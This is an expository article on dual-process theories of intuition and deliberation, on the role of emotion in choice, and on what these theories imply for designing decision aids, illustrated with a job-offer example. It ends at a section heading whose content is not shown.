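# Intuition, emotion and deliberation in decision making, and whether decision aids should support intuitive reasoning

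## Intuition, deliberation and what a decision aid can support

People make decisions by working through reasons, by trusting hunches and feelings, and most often by a mixture of the two. For about fifty years psychologists have studied how these ways of deciding relate and which leads to better decisions. Their findings matter to people who build decision aids, meaning displays, programs or AI systems meant to help a person decide, because the builder has to choose which kind of thinking to support. Older writing on computers in business calls them "decision support systems". Medicine has its own branch of the field, and *Investing in Deliberation*, by Elwyn, Frosch and colleagues, treats decision aids as interventions that support patients who face tough decisions.

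Ruth, for example, has a week to answer an offer of a job in another city. She has made a table comparing her pay and rent now with what they would be after the move, and the new job comes out slightly ahead. But she feels dread whenever she pictures going. She also remembers moving for work once before, six years ago, and spending a lonely first winter. She strongly feels that she should turn the job down, but she can't quite say why.

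### Intuition, affect and deliberation

Ruth's sense that she should refuse is an intuition, a judgement that comes quickly and without steps she could report. Her table comes from deliberation, which is slow, effortful thinking in which a person holds options or rules in mind and works through them. Researchers often call the processing behind intuition Type 1 and the processing behind deliberation Type 2; popular books call them System 1 and System 2. Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, dropped the "System" labels because they suggest that exactly two brain systems are responsible. They distinguish the types by whether they need working memory, the small mental store in which people keep things while thinking about them. Type 2 processing needs it, while Type 1 processing runs by itself once triggered.

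Working memory matters here because it makes hypothetical thinking possible. To find out whether she could afford the new flat, Ruth has to imagine a budget with a different rent and keep the imagined figures apart from the ones in her bank account. Evans and Stanovich call this separation cognitive decoupling. On their account, speed tends to go along with the type of processing but doesn't define it, so an accountant might run through Ruth's budget in seconds and still be deliberating rather than relying on intuition. They also reject the idea that errors always come from Type 1 processing and right answers always come from Type 2 processing. *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* (De Neys, 2022) questions some critical assumptions of the popular fast-and-slow models.

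Ruth also feels dread. Slovic, Finucane and colleagues (2012), in *The Affect Heuristic*, define affect as a quality of "goodness" or "badness" that a person experiences as a feeling, consciously or not. Affect can be as faint as a slight distaste at the name of the new city, but in Ruth it has grown into a full emotion, with a knot in the stomach and an urge to think about something else. An emotion differs from an intuition because an intuition is a judgement, such as "This job is wrong for me", and can be false. But Ruth may well be reading the dread as a sign about the job, in which case her hunch rests on it. If the dread really comes from a bad week at home, the hunch rests on something that has no bearing on the job.

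In everyday speech, guesses and insights also pass for intuition. Someone who guesses has no sense that one answer is better than another. An intuition usually comes with some feeling that something is right or wrong, and it draws on cues, the pieces of information a judgement can use, even when the person couldn't list them. An insight arrives suddenly, as an intuition does, but the person can then explain it. Suppose Ruth, after days of making no progress, suddenly sees that she could take the job for six months and sublet her flat. Once she has the idea, she can explain exactly why it solves her problem.

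The memory of the lonely winter is harder to classify. It may affect how Ruth feels about moving without her noticing, or she may list what went wrong last time and check the list against the new offer. Tarvirdians, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2026) met this difficulty in *Reflecti-Mate* when building a program to sort people's written thoughts about large life decisions. Because a thought about past experience can come from intuition or from reasoning, they make no claim about the mental process behind any particular sentence. The same limit applies to most decision aids, since they have to work from what Ruth types.

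### Two standards for a good judgement

Any comparison of intuition with deliberation needs a standard of success, and researchers use two. A judgement is coherent if it obeys the rules of logic or probability, and it meets the standard of correspondence if it matches what turns out to be true. Polonioli (2015), in *The uses and abuses of the coherence–correspondence distinction*, credits the psychologist Kenneth Hammond with introducing the distinction to the study of judgement.

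Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 90% chance that her new employer will keep its office in that city open for two years, and a 10% chance that it will close. Her judgement is coherent because the two figures add up to 100%, as the rules of probability require. But if half of all such offices close within two years, her judgement is badly wrong even though it is coherent.

One closure wouldn't prove this, since unlikely things happen, so forecasting researchers score many forecasts together. A common measure is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better. If Ruth gave ten such offices a 90% chance of staying open and five closed, she would score 0.01 for each office that stayed open and 0.81 for each that closed, an average of 0.41. Someone who said 50% every time would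 score 0.25. Someone who gave each office a 55% chance of staying open and a 50% chance of closing would break the rules of probability, because the two add up to 105%, but would still score about 0.25 on the staying-open forecasts, much better than Ruth.

Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *How generalizable is good judgment*, report that most earlier studies found only weak links between coherence and accuracy. They then tested "superforecasters", the most accurate 2% of participants in a series of geopolitical forecasting tournaments. On laboratory tests of coherence, superforecasters tied with or beat both ordinary forecasters and undergraduates. This suggests that the two skills can go together, but it doesn't show that either produces the other. Superforecasters also scored above the average forecaster on intelligence, which probably helps with both.

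Coherence and correspondence are standards for the finished judgement, however the person reached it. Coherence has some link to deliberation, since people check consistency by working through steps, and correspondence has some link to intuition, since people often judge distances and speeds at a glance. But a deliberate judgement can also be tested for correspondence, as when an engineer calculates when a bridge will fail and then waits to see whether it does.

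Neither standard applies to part of Ruth's decision. Whether the office stays open is a matter of fact, and so, roughly, is whether she will be lonely, but nobody can look up later how much loneliness a higher salary is worth to her. This is one reason studies of aids for personal decisions often measure how people feel about the decision or the aid, which is a weaker test than accuracy.

### Four ways to support intuition

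Designers who say an aid "supports intuition" may mean quite different things, and evidence for one doesn't carry over to the others.

An aid can show information so that a person sees the pattern without calculating. Ruth's table could become two maps side by side, with her friends, office and flat marked on each. Evans, Katsikopoulos and Foster (2009), in *Coherence and Correspondence in Engineering Design Evaluations*, draw on Hammond's finding that pictures and physical models, taken in all at once, favour intuition, while numbers that arrive one after another favour analysis. (This Evans is an engineer, not the psychologist discussed above.) They applied this at a robot contest at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where 49 students looked at pairs of classmates' robots and predicted which would do better. Before some predictions the students answered analytic questions, such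 as which robot had more parts, and before others they answered questions meant to bring out intuition, such as which robot was faster. Their predictions agreed better with an expert ranking after the intuitive questions.

The result is suggestive, but the experimenters designed the task to favour intuition by letting the students judge the robots only by their appearance. Speed also matters more to winning than the number of parts, so the intuitive questions may simply have directed the students to better cues. The final question was also worded differently, with one version asking who would win and the other asking what each robot would score.

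Training, by contrast, tries to improve the intuitions themselves. In *Augmenting Intuition*, Danry and Maes (2026) point to radiologists, who learn to detect abnormalities in medical images within milliseconds, and to evidence that structured practice with feedback speeds up this learning. Such training needs a "valid environment", one in which cues are reliably linked to outcomes, so that experience can teach sound intuitions. Mellers and colleagues similarly note that experts make better predictions when they get regular, clear feedback and repeated chances to learn, as weather forecasters and bridge players do. Ruth has moved for work once, and no program can give her a hundred practice moves with feedback on each, so an aid that trains intuitions has little to offer her.

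Recording intuitions is a more modest option. Ruth could rate from 0 to 10 how much she wants to go before she opens the table, and the aid could save the rating. With enough users and a follow-up a year later, the aid's designers could find out how much these first ratings predict. Danry and Maes go further and discuss sensors that track eye movements, facial expressions and the skin changes that accompany arousal, as well as early attempts to detect gut feelings directly. The problem of the dread arises here too. A sensor on Ruth's skin might detect that she is agitated while she reads the job offer, without showing whether the job is the cause.

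Finally, an aid can prompt people to put hunches and feelings into words. Tarvirdians and colleagues built Reflecti-Mate, a conversational agent whose questions draw out feelings and past experience alongside facts. They describe its aim as applying deliberate elaboration to all of a person's thoughts, including intuitive ones. Such an aid gives people more to deliberate about but leaves the intuitive process much as it was. A designer could think that worthwhile without wanting anyone to decide by gut feeling.

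### Three ways to respect a thinking style

A person's thinking style, called cognitive style in older work, is their usual preference for intuition or deliberation, as distinct from their ability at either. Researchers mostly measure it with questionnaires. Evans and Stanovich warn against confusing styles with types of processing. In their view, styles are differences of degree in how people go about Type 2 thinking. Someone with an intuitive style can still use working memory to deliberate, for example when doing a budget.

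The most familiar proposal is to fit a decision aid to the user's thinking style, so that Ruth, who usually decides by feel, gets pictures and stories while her more analytical colleague gets the table. This proposal rests on the matching claim, that people decide better with an aid fitted to their own thinking style than with the aid that is best on average. For the claim to hold, Ruth must do better with the pictures than with the table. If the table helps her a little and her colleague a lot, and the pictures help both of them less, both should get the table. Doubts about the claim go back at least to 1983, when the article *Cognitive Style as a Basis for MIS and DSS Designs* described the belief in fitting systems to users' styles as common, and concluded that the research couldn't support design guidelines and that more of it was unlikely to help.

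Leaving a person's reasoning style alone is a weaker demand. Koon (2025), in *A Beautiful Mind*, argues that people mix intuition, rules of thumb and formal analysis, will go on doing so, and should have tools that don't force one strategy on them. Ruth would decide where and when to use the AI, perhaps to test a hunch or perhaps only to check the rent. But Koon also wants tools to challenge users to reason more effectively. This conflicts with leaving their style alone, since a tool that keeps asking Ruth for counterarguments interferes with how she reasons. Koon offers design principles but doesn't test them, so the paper can't show how much challenge is too much.

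The remaining option is for the aid to raise what the user's style of reasoning neglects. Tarvirdians and colleagues give the example of two people with a job offer like Ruth's. One keeps returning to excitement and fear of regret and hardly considers the logistics of moving, while the other compares salaries and never considers the distance from family. Their agent keeps to the user's dominant way of reasoning but raises the kinds of consideration that the user has given little or no attention. If the user says that the omission is deliberate, the agent should drop the subject.

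Fitting an aid to how someone thinks and filling in what their thinking leaves out often call for opposite designs. An aid fitted to Ruth would help her explore her dread, while one that fills in the gaps would direct her to the rent and the commute. The designers of either aid could honestly say that they respect how she thinks.

### Why most aids serve deliberation, and who objects

Most decision aids have tried to make people deliberate more. Danry and Maes describe the usual techniques: making users commit to an answer before the software shows its own, asking chains of Socratic questions, and playing devil's advocate. *Thinking Twice* (2026) uses the first technique, showing the AI's output only after the user's first decision and then letting the user revise that decision.

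The case for this rests on findings that Danry and Maes themselves accept. Prompts to check accuracy, explain one's reasoning or consider alternatives can make people better at telling good information from bad. *Thinking Twice* also cites research in which people who decided before seeing the AI's output were more accurate than people working without AI. But that comparison can't show that deciding first helped, because the people with AI also had its advice.

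Danry and Maes mainly object that reflection takes effort and interrupts whatever else a person is doing. People therefore reflect only now and then, and prompting them to do so doesn't directly improve the fast judgements they make the rest of the time. But Danry and Maes call reflection essential for novel, ambiguous or high-stakes problems. Ruth's decision is surely one of those, so their argument is a stronger objection to constant prompting in everyday work than to her table.

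The 2013 review *Combining deliberation and intuition in patient decision support* found that many patient decision aids push patients towards analysis without solid theory or evidence for doing so. It warned that an aid that supports only deliberation may even harm the process by which patients work out what they want. The review drew on research from other fields to argue for combining deliberation and intuition, but left open when the combination leads to better outcomes.

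Scherer, de Vries and colleagues (2015), in *Trust in deliberation*, tested deliberation tasks for medical decisions and concluded that they may often fail to correct bias, and may make patients feel better about a decision without improving it. In one of their studies, people's confidence came from confirmation bias, the habit of favouring reasons for what one already believes, rather than from the effort they had put in. These findings are a reason not to treat a patient's confidence as proof that an aid has worked. They do not support intuition as such, since a patient who becomes surer of a bad choice might have made the same choice by gut feeling.

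## Theories of intuitive and deliberative thinking

A designer deciding whether a decision aid should support intuition needs some idea of how intuition and deliberation work together, and psychologists disagree about this. Much of their argument has been over one puzzle. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? "Ten cents" comes to mind at once, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The right answer is five cents.

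### Intuition answers first, and deliberation may step in

The best-known explanation of the mistake is the "default-interventionist" theory of Evans, Stanovich and Kahneman, whereby people rely on intuitive Type 1 processing by default and deliberative Type 2 processing intervenes only some of the time. Kahneman's book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* made these two systems famous.

Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Asked the price of the ball, people easily subtract $1 from $1.10 and think of ten cents. They may give that answer, or they may hold it back, call the price of the ball x and solve 2x + 1 = 1.10, which gives five cents. They need working memory to do the algebra while setting aside the tempting answer. According to dual-process theory, most people don't get that far because people avoid mental effort when they can. Stanovich adds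 that they must also have learned the right rules, which he calls "mindware". A wrong answer may therefore come from someone who never checked, or from someone who checked but couldn't set up the equation.

The theory had decent evidence. De Neys recounts that people who get such problems right tend to take longer and score higher on tests of cognitive ability, and that people do worse when experimenters hurry them or make them memorise something at the same time. The link with ability is ambiguous, though, because able people may be better at correcting a bad hunch or may have better hunches to begin with.

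If the default-interventionist theory is right, an aid should prompt users to check a hunch before they act on it. For the bat-and-ball puzzle, it could display, "Add your two prices together. Do they make $1.10?" This works well because anyone can check the answer. Ruth has no such check for her hunch about the job. A prompt might make her think for longer, but neither she nor the aid could determine whether her second answer was better than her first.

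### Two systems that run side by side

Seymour Epstein, a personality psychologist, had a higher opinion of intuition. In his cognitive-experiential self-theory, people have two systems that run all the time and influence each other. The experiential system learns from experience and works through associations, images, stories and feelings. The rational system works through language and rules of inference. Epstein thought both had merits. The experiential system gets people through most of ordinary life and is a source of passion and creativity, while the rational system can handle abstractions and consider the long term. He also devised a questionnaire to measure how much a person relies on each.

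De Neys describes a choice that brings intuition and deliberation into conflict. You win a prize if you draw a red marble from one of two trays. The small tray holds ten marbles, one of them red, and the large tray holds 100, nine of them red. The small tray gives you a 10% chance and the large tray 9%, yet people often prefer the large tray because it has more red marbles. When Veronika Denes-Raj and Epstein ran a version of this with jelly beans in the 1990s, some people said they knew the odds were worse but felt they had a better chance with more red beans. This fits Epstein's theory well, since these people had both answers in mind and went with the felt one. But a default-interventionist could say that these people deliberated but failed to override their intuition.

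On Epstein's account, a person given the bat-and-ball problem would start forming a hunch and calculating the answer at the same time. The calculation takes longer, so people who answer quickly do so before they finish it.

De Neys objects that a mind running both systems in parallel would waste effort, since it would deliberate even when the hunch was good. He adds that if the fast system waits for the slow one, people can't act fast, and if it doesn't wait, nothing can detect a conflict between the two before the person acts. Some commentators on his article still defended parallel models. His criticism seems to apply to the idea that deliberation always runs in full, rather than to Epstein's weaker and more useful point that feelings continue to affect people while they reason.

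Epstein's theory gives a designer a reason to present the same facts in two forms, one for each system. For the trays, the aid could print the percentages and also draw both trays at the same size, with 100 marbles in each. The small tray would then show ten red marbles and the other nine, so the picture would favor the same tray as the percentages. An aid for Ruth might put an account of an ordinary Tuesday in the new city next to her table. But a vivid story can outweigh the figures even when it is unrepresentative.

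### A continuum of thinking and a continuum of tasks

*Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making* (Dhami and Mumpower, 2018) describes Hammond's cognitive continuum theory, in which thinking moves along a line from intuition to analysis rather than dividing into two kinds. Hammond called the middle of the line "quasirationality", a term he took from his teacher Egon Brunswik, and thought that clinicians often work there. Two patients with the same illness may show different symptoms, so a clinician has to let one cue stand in for another, and finds it hard to explain afterwards how they reached the judgement.

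Tasks lie on a continuum of their own, and their features pull a person's thinking towards one end or the other. Hammond and three colleagues listed these features in 1987:

| Feature of the task | Draws people towards intuition | Draws people towards analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cues | Many (more than about five) | Few |
| Source of the cues | The person's own senses | Reliable measurement |
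| Display | All cues at once | One cue after another |
| Values a cue can take | Continuous and varied | Either-or, or a few steps |
| Overlap between cues | High | Low |
| Weight each cue deserves | About equal | Unequal |
| Relation of cues to outcome | Straight-line | Curved or irregular |
| Splitting the task into parts | Hard | Easy |
| Formula or principle | None available | Available |
| Certainty of the outcome | Low | High |
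| Time | Short | Long |

If a dozen overlapping cues all deserve about the same weight, a rough overall impression will come close to the truth, because an error on one cue hardly matters. If there are three cues and a formula that connects them, a rough impression will be less accurate than a calculation. Hammond's main claim was that people perform best when their way of thinking matches the task.

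Most of these features place the bat and ball problem at the analytic end, since it has two exact figures, a principle that settles the answer and no time pressure. The theory explains why people who say "ten cents" fail, because they are using the wrong kind of thinking for the task. It explains less well why they think that way, since a task with these features should have drawn them towards analysis. The round numbers may make subtraction too inviting, but the list doesn't include that feature. Real tasks also rarely fall on one side of every row, so unless researchers place a task on the continuum before they see the results, they can explain any result afterwards by stressing whichever rows suit it.

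The practical advice for designers is to fit the display to the task. A display can determine how many cues people see and whether they see them together, though it can't make an uncertain outcome certain. Hammond's team, for instance, showed highway engineers the same roads as filmstrips, bar graphs and formulas. This advice differs from the matching claim, which concerns the fit between an aid and its user. On Hammond's view, Ruth and her analytical colleague should get the same display if they face the same job offer.

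### One kind of process

Arie Kruglanski and Gerd Gigerenzer argued in 2011 that intuitive and deliberate judgements rest on the same principles, with both using rules that lead from a cue to a conclusion. For example, a fielder catches a high ball by running so that the angle of their gaze stays constant. Most fielders do this without being able to describe the rule, but a coach could teach it in words and a beginner could follow it deliberately. Rules differ in how readily they come to mind and how hard they are to apply.

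In the bat and ball puzzle, the answer "ten cents" comes from a sound rule for finding a missing part, which is to subtract the known part from the total. The rule fails here because $1 is the difference between the two prices, not the price of the bat. Algebra is also a rule, but people have practised it less and find it harder to use. On this view, explaining why some people get the answer right does not require a second kind of processing.

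Melnikoff and Bargh, commenting on De Neys's article, argue that if there were two types of process, speed, lack of effort and lack of intention should occur together. But researchers have found processes that are fast but intentional, and others that start spontaneously but take effort. These findings count more against popular versions of the theory than against Evans and Stanovich's version, which doesn't define the types by speed.

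The parallel constraint satisfaction model is a computational version of the single-process idea. Forst and Glöckner (2026), in *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model*, tested it on choices between two stocks. Four experts forecast whether each stock would do well or badly, and participants could see how often each expert had been right. In one choice, the experts had been right 87, 87, 76 and 60 times out of 100. The first expected both stocks to do well, the second favoured stock A, and the other two favoured stock B.

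Someone could choose between the stocks step by step in several ways. They could follow the expert with the best record among those whose forecasts differ between the stocks, which gives A. They could count favourable forecasts, which gives B by three to two. Or they could weight each expert by how far the expert's record beats a coin toss, adding the weight for a favourable forecast and subtracting it for an unfavourable one, which gives A by 38 points to 36.

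The model is a network with a node for each expert and a node for each stock. A favourable forecast links an expert to a stock so that activity in one raises activity in the other, while an unfavourable forecast links them so that activity in one lowers activity in the other. Because the links run both ways, a stock that gets ahead strengthens the experts who favour it, and they in turn strengthen the stock. The computer updates all the nodes repeatedly until they settle, and the more active stock is the choice. The number of updates predicts how long a person will take to decide, and the final gap in activity between the stocks predicts how confident they will be. Unlike the step-by-step rules, the model allows extra information to speed up a decision if that information fits with the rest.

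Forst and Glöckner gave 60 such choices to 128 people online. They asked 67 to decide intuitively and as quickly as possible, and 61 to reflect and take their time. The second group took much longer and felt that they had decided more consciously, so the instructions worked. If deliberation were a different process, more people in that group should have followed one of the step-by-step rules, but the mix of strategies did not differ between the groups. The network model fitted most people best in both. Those who deliberated did make better choices, judged by probability theory, and their decision times and confidence fitted the network model more closely.

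This is good evidence that, on this kind of task, telling people to deliberate makes them do the same thing more carefully. It is weaker evidence about other kinds of task, because all the information was in view in a small grid, which suits a process that takes everything in at once, and there was no tempting wrong answer to resist. The experiment therefore can't show that solving 2x + 1 = 1.10 is the same process as blurting out "ten cents". Glöckner also helped to develop the model, so a test by a sceptic would be useful.

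If one process underlies both intuition and deliberation, a decision aid has little reason to push people toward either. It should improve the inputs to that process. For the stocks, that means showing how reliable each expert is and making misreadings unlikely. In this model, deliberation mostly checks and corrects the person's picture of the problem, so asking "Have you left anything out?" would be more useful than saying "Think harder."

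### When competing intuitions start deliberation

De Neys keeps the default-interventionist idea that intuition comes first, but he disputes two features of the older theories, which he calls exclusivity and the switch.

Exclusivity is the assumption that people can reach some answers only by deliberating, so that anyone who correctly answers "five cents" to the bat-and-ball problem must have deliberated. De Neys thinks the evidence is against it, mainly because in two-response experiments many of the people who settle on the right answer had already given it as their first, hurried response. He admits that no experiment can rule exclusivity out, because nobody knows how short a time limit must be to prevent all deliberation, and a defender can always say that the limit was too long.

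De Neys's other criticism doesn't depend on experiments. People don't deliberate about everything, so something must tell them when to start. The traditional answer is that System 2 monitors hunches and takes over when one conflicts with its own answer. But to notice that "ten cents" conflicts with "five cents" in the bat-and-ball puzzle, System 2 must already have worked out "five cents", so it must already be switched on. Kahneman's version has System 2 monitoring at low effort. De Neys replies that if a low-effort check can find the right answer, high effort is unnecessary, and if it can't, it has nothing to compare the hunch with. Adding a third system to detect the conflict doesn't help, because it would also need both answers first. The claim that people never switch unless somebody tells them to is consistent, but it doesn't account for those who solve the puzzle unprompted.

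His own solution is to let intuition supply both answers. Through schooling and practice, he suggests, many people have come to produce "five cents" automatically too, though often more weakly than "ten cents". Each intuition has a strength between 0 and 1, and the mind automatically registers how close the two are:

U = 1 − |I₁ − I₂|

Here I₁ and I₂ are the strengths and U is uncertainty. When U passes a threshold, deliberation starts.

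As an invented example, suppose the uncertainty threshold for deliberation is 0.7. For Tom, "ten cents" has strength 0.8 and "five cents" 0.3. His uncertainty is 0.5, so he says "ten cents" and moves on, perhaps with a faint doubt. For Priya, the strengths are 0.8 and 0.7. Her uncertainty is 0.9, so she stops to think. For a maths teacher, "ten cents" has strength 0.2 and "five cents" 0.9. Uncertainty is 0.3, so the teacher says "five cents" straight away. The same mechanism can therefore produce a quick wrong answer, a slow answer or a quick right answer.

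Once Priya is deliberating, she may suppress one of the intuitions, work through a calculation, or look for reasons to believe what she already thinks. Each of these changes the strengths of her intuitions. If the algebra lowers the strength of "ten cents" to 0.3, her uncertainty falls to 0.6 and she stops. If she looks for a reason to believe "ten cents" and can't find one, its strength may drop to 0.7, level with "five cents", so her uncertainty rises and she keeps deliberating. Deliberation in this model doesn't guarantee a right answer, since she might have found a bad reason and stopped there.

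De Neys calls this a working model, and its formula is clearly provisional. It gives the same U for two weak intuitions, at 0.1 each, as for two strong ones, at 0.9 each. He suggests multiplying U by both strengths, which would make the result small for the weak pair and large for the strong pair. But someone who meets a wholly unfamiliar question has no intuitions, so both strengths are zero and so is the product. The revised formula would then give no reason to deliberate in the one case where he thinks people must.

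An aid built on this model would prompt people only when their intuitions disagree. It can't measure how strong the intuitions are, but De Neys thinks people are aware of their uncertainty and can report it, so the aid could ask how sure they are. This wouldn't help Tom, who is wrong and fairly sure of himself. To help him, the aid would need some other sign of trouble, such as a conflict between his answer and its own. A slower remedy that follows from the model is to train people until the right intuition becomes the stronger one. De Neys cites some promising training studies but says there is little direct evidence so far that deliberate answers become automatic in this way.

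### What the commentators said

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published De Neys's article with 34 commentaries and his response. Stanovich and Toplak said that he was attacking a straw man, because reasoning researchers had dropped exclusivity about twenty years before. They pointed out that statistics teachers come to find the rules of probability so obvious that they forget what it was like not to know them. De Neys answered that theorists had used such learning to explain only the rare expert, and that as late as 2013 Evans and Stanovich still took worse performance under memory load as a sign that correct answers need Type 2 thinking. Both sides now accept that ordinary people can reach some correct answers by intuition, and they disagree mostly about when the field abandoned exclusivity.

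Handley, Ghasemi and Bialek raised a more serious problem about what these intuitions respond to. They had earlier found that people seem to sense whether an argument is logically valid. Later work suggested that people were reacting to a surface feature, because the conclusion of a valid argument tends to match the wording of its premises. When the researchers wrote invalid arguments with the same match, the apparent sense of logic was just as strong. An intuition can therefore be right for the wrong reason, and it will fail when the surface feature no longer goes with the correct answer. De Neys doubts that people have merely picked up accidental cues across so many kinds of problem, though he agrees that experiments will have to settle the question. The answer matters to designers because, if Handley and colleagues are right, a trained intuition is only as reliable as the link between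 the cue and the truth. A valid environment is one where that link is reliable.

Kołeczek and Sekerdej criticised the bat-and-ball problem because people may remember "five cents" from having seen it before. If the pair instead costs $2.60 and the bat costs $2 more than the ball, the answer is 30 cents, which nobody has practised. They suggest that the rival intuition is often only "that looks wrong" or "this needs algebra". This seems a sensible revision, because it keeps the idea that conflicting intuitions start deliberation without requiring intuition to solve equations.

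They also pointed out that instructions to think, or print that is hard to read, can trigger deliberation, and proposed that the trigger might be any lack of smoothness in thinking. De Neys accepted that his model needs to allow for outside prompts. But he thinks the smoothness proposal leaves the original question unanswered, because one still has to explain why "ten cents" should feel less than smooth to someone who hasn't been prompted.

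Newman and Thompson objected that an older theory already explained when people deliberate. In that theory, a "feeling of rightness" comes with each intuitive answer, and people deliberate when the feeling is weak. They added that people can also be very sure that something is wrong. Someone asked whether Edinburgh is the capital of Botswana will say no with complete confidence, even if they can't name the real capital. A firefighter may suddenly feel that a building is unsafe and get everybody out. De Neys replied that a sense of wrongness is just a very weak intuition in favour of an answer, which produces high uncertainty and so deliberation. This fits the Botswana example, where the person goes on to search their memory, better than the firefighter example, where the person doesn't stop to think. To explain the firefighter's reaction, De Neys would have to count "get out" as a strong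 intuition in its own right.

Grüning and Krueger asked what happens when several intuitions favour the same option. Suppose a cupcake's taste appeals with a strength of 0.8, while an apple appeals for its taste at 0.6, its healthiness at 0.5 and three minor virtues at 0.1 each. If only the strongest intuition for each option counts, the cupcake wins by 0.8 to 0.6. If the intuitions add up, the apple wins by 1.4 to 0.8. De Neys agreed that this is an open question that experiments could answer. The effect of any decision aid that lists many small points in favour of an option depends on the answer.

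Others wanted to drop the distinction. Hayes, Stephens and Dunn would treat reasoning as ordinary choice with several cues, in which evidence for each answer builds up until one reaches a threshold. On this view, evidence for "ten cents" and "five cents" builds up at different rates. Melnikoff and Bargh argued that the switch is a puzzle only for people who believe in two systems, since a person can learn from experience which kinds of problem benefit from effort. De Neys conceded that there is no evidence for a difference in kind. He keeps the two labels because he finds them useful for organising research, and he says that single-process theorists still have to explain when people put in more effort. That point is fair, although learning from experience looks like the start of an explanation.

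### A choice rule with two systems

These theories concern what goes on in the mind, and most of them don't predict how often people will choose each option from a list. Masatlioglu and Vu (2025), in *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking*, supply a formula for that. The probability that a person picks option x from a menu is

P(x) = (1 − α) × w(x) / W + α × B(x)

The cognitive weight α, between 0 and 1, is the probability that a person chooses by deliberation. B(x) is 1 if x is the best option on the menu by the person's considered ranking, and 0 otherwise. When the person chooses by intuition instead, the probability of choosing each option is its pull, w(x), divided by W, the total pull of everything on the menu. An option's pull can come from being familiar or eye-catching, and need not match its merits. The intuitive part of the formula on its own is a standard model of choice called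 Luce's rule.

Suppose that four phone plans are on sale. Plan A is the best but has a dull name, so its pull is 1, while each of the others has a pull of 3. Let α be 0.2, so that 20% of customers deliberate and choose A, while the rest choose intuitively, in proportion to pull. When A competes with one other plan, 40% of customers choose it. When it competes with two, 31% choose it and 34% choose each rival. A therefore comes last on every menu of two or three plans that includes it, and would look like the worst plan to anyone judging by sales. But when all four plans are on the menu, A comes first, with 28% against 24% for each of the others. This happens because the intuitive customers mostly split among three catchy names, while those who deliberate all choose A. It can't happen under Luce's rule, because a plan that sells less than another on one menu must sell less on every menu that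 has both.

The formula also implies that A, the best option, keeps at least 20% of customers however many inferior plans arrive. Under Luce's rule and most models that market researchers use, its share would shrink towards zero. Preferences can also be circular. Suppose three options have a considered ranking of A over B over C, their pulls are 1, 2 and 3 respectively, and α is one quarter. A then ties with B, B beats C with 55%, and C beats A with 56%. This happens only when pull and merit rank the options differently.

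These patterns distinguish the formula from Luce's rule and its close relatives. But Masatlioglu and Vu note that their model is a special case of random utility models, a much larger family in which a person's preferences vary at random from one occasion to the next, and other models in that family can produce the same patterns. A good fit also doesn't show that people have two systems, because the same formula would describe someone who remembers the best option with probability α, or someone who follows a recommendation with that probability.

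Masatlioglu and Vu fitted the formula to choices that 88 people made between smaller, earlier payments and larger, later ones, such as 7 Dutch guilders in a week or 10 in seven weeks. After adjusting for the number of parameters, it explained 95% of the variation, against 45% for the usual logit model and 89% for the best of the other standard models they fitted. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the formula had four parameters and the data were only six percentages. The good fits they report on a varied collection of other data sets are stronger evidence.

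Unlike De Neys's model, the formula does not explain what starts deliberation, because α is the same for every menu. Masatlioglu and Vu also consider a version in which α varies between menus. With three options, that version can fit any set of choices in which every option has some chance of being chosen, except those that obey Luce's rule, so it is almost impossible to disprove. The formula also treats deliberation as infallible, which Evans and Stanovich would not accept.

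Still, in the model, a decision aid can improve choices in two ways. It can raise α by getting people to deliberate more often, or it can raise the pull of the better option, so that people who don't deliberate are more likely to choose it. The second way requires nothing of the user, but the designer has to know which option is better and want the user to choose it. Masatlioglu and Vu also work out how an online shop should order its products if intuitive customers favour whatever is near the top and a high position makes a product look better even to those who deliberate. In one of their examples, the most profitable order puts the product that customers would like best on its own merits at the bottom of the list.

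## Evidence on emotion from brain injury and bodily signals

Emotion plays little part in most theories of intuition and deliberation. Epstein included feelings in his experiential system, but people can get the bat-and-ball problem wrong without feeling anything about it. Dread, however, is most of Ruth's reason for refusing the job. To find out whether such feelings help people choose, neurologists have studied patients whose emotions changed after brain damage, and psychologists have measured sweat and heartbeats in healthy people.

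### Three accounts of how feelings guide choice

The neurologist Antonio Damasio proposed the somatic marker hypothesis, which holds that bodily reactions learned from experience help people make decisions. *The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex* (Damasio, 1996) describes how this would work. When a choice turns out badly, the person has an emotional reaction, with changes in the body such as a racing heart. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the front of the brain, stores a link between that kind of situation and that reaction. When a similar situation comes up, the region sets off the reaction again, and the bodily state marks the option as bad. The person can drop that option at once and reason about the few that remain. Markers are therefore supposed to make deliberation manageable rather than replace it.

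Damasio allows that markers may be conscious, like a gut feeling, or may bias a choice without the person noticing. He also thinks the brain can often skip the body, using an "as if body loop" to produce the pattern of activity that a bodily reaction would have caused. This makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because finding no change in someone's body doesn't show that there was no marker.

Slovic and his colleagues describe a mental shortcut called the affect heuristic. According to Danielson's *Decision Making, Fast or Slow* (2021), people who feel good about something tend to think its benefits are high and its risks low, and people who feel bad about it tend to think the reverse. In one experiment, Slovic's group told people that nuclear power had large benefits. Those people then tended to judge it less risky, although they had learned nothing about its risks. The shortcut works well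 enough when people's likes and dislikes come from experience, but an advertiser can abuse it by making a dangerous product look pleasant.

*Risk as feelings* (2001), by George Loewenstein and three colleagues, separates the feelings people expect to have later from the feelings they have while deciding. Ruth's expectation that she will be lonely next winter is a prediction she could put in her table, while her dread is something she feels now. Loewenstein's group argued that the feelings people have while deciding respond strongly to how vivid and near an event is, and only weakly to how likely it is. They also argued that when feeling and judgement disagree, people often follow their feelings. Someone may accept that flying is safer than driving and still drive. Damasio was mainly interested in people who choose badly because they feel too little, and Loewenstein in people whose feelings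 lead them to choose against their own better judgement, so both could be right.

### A card game for patients who decide badly

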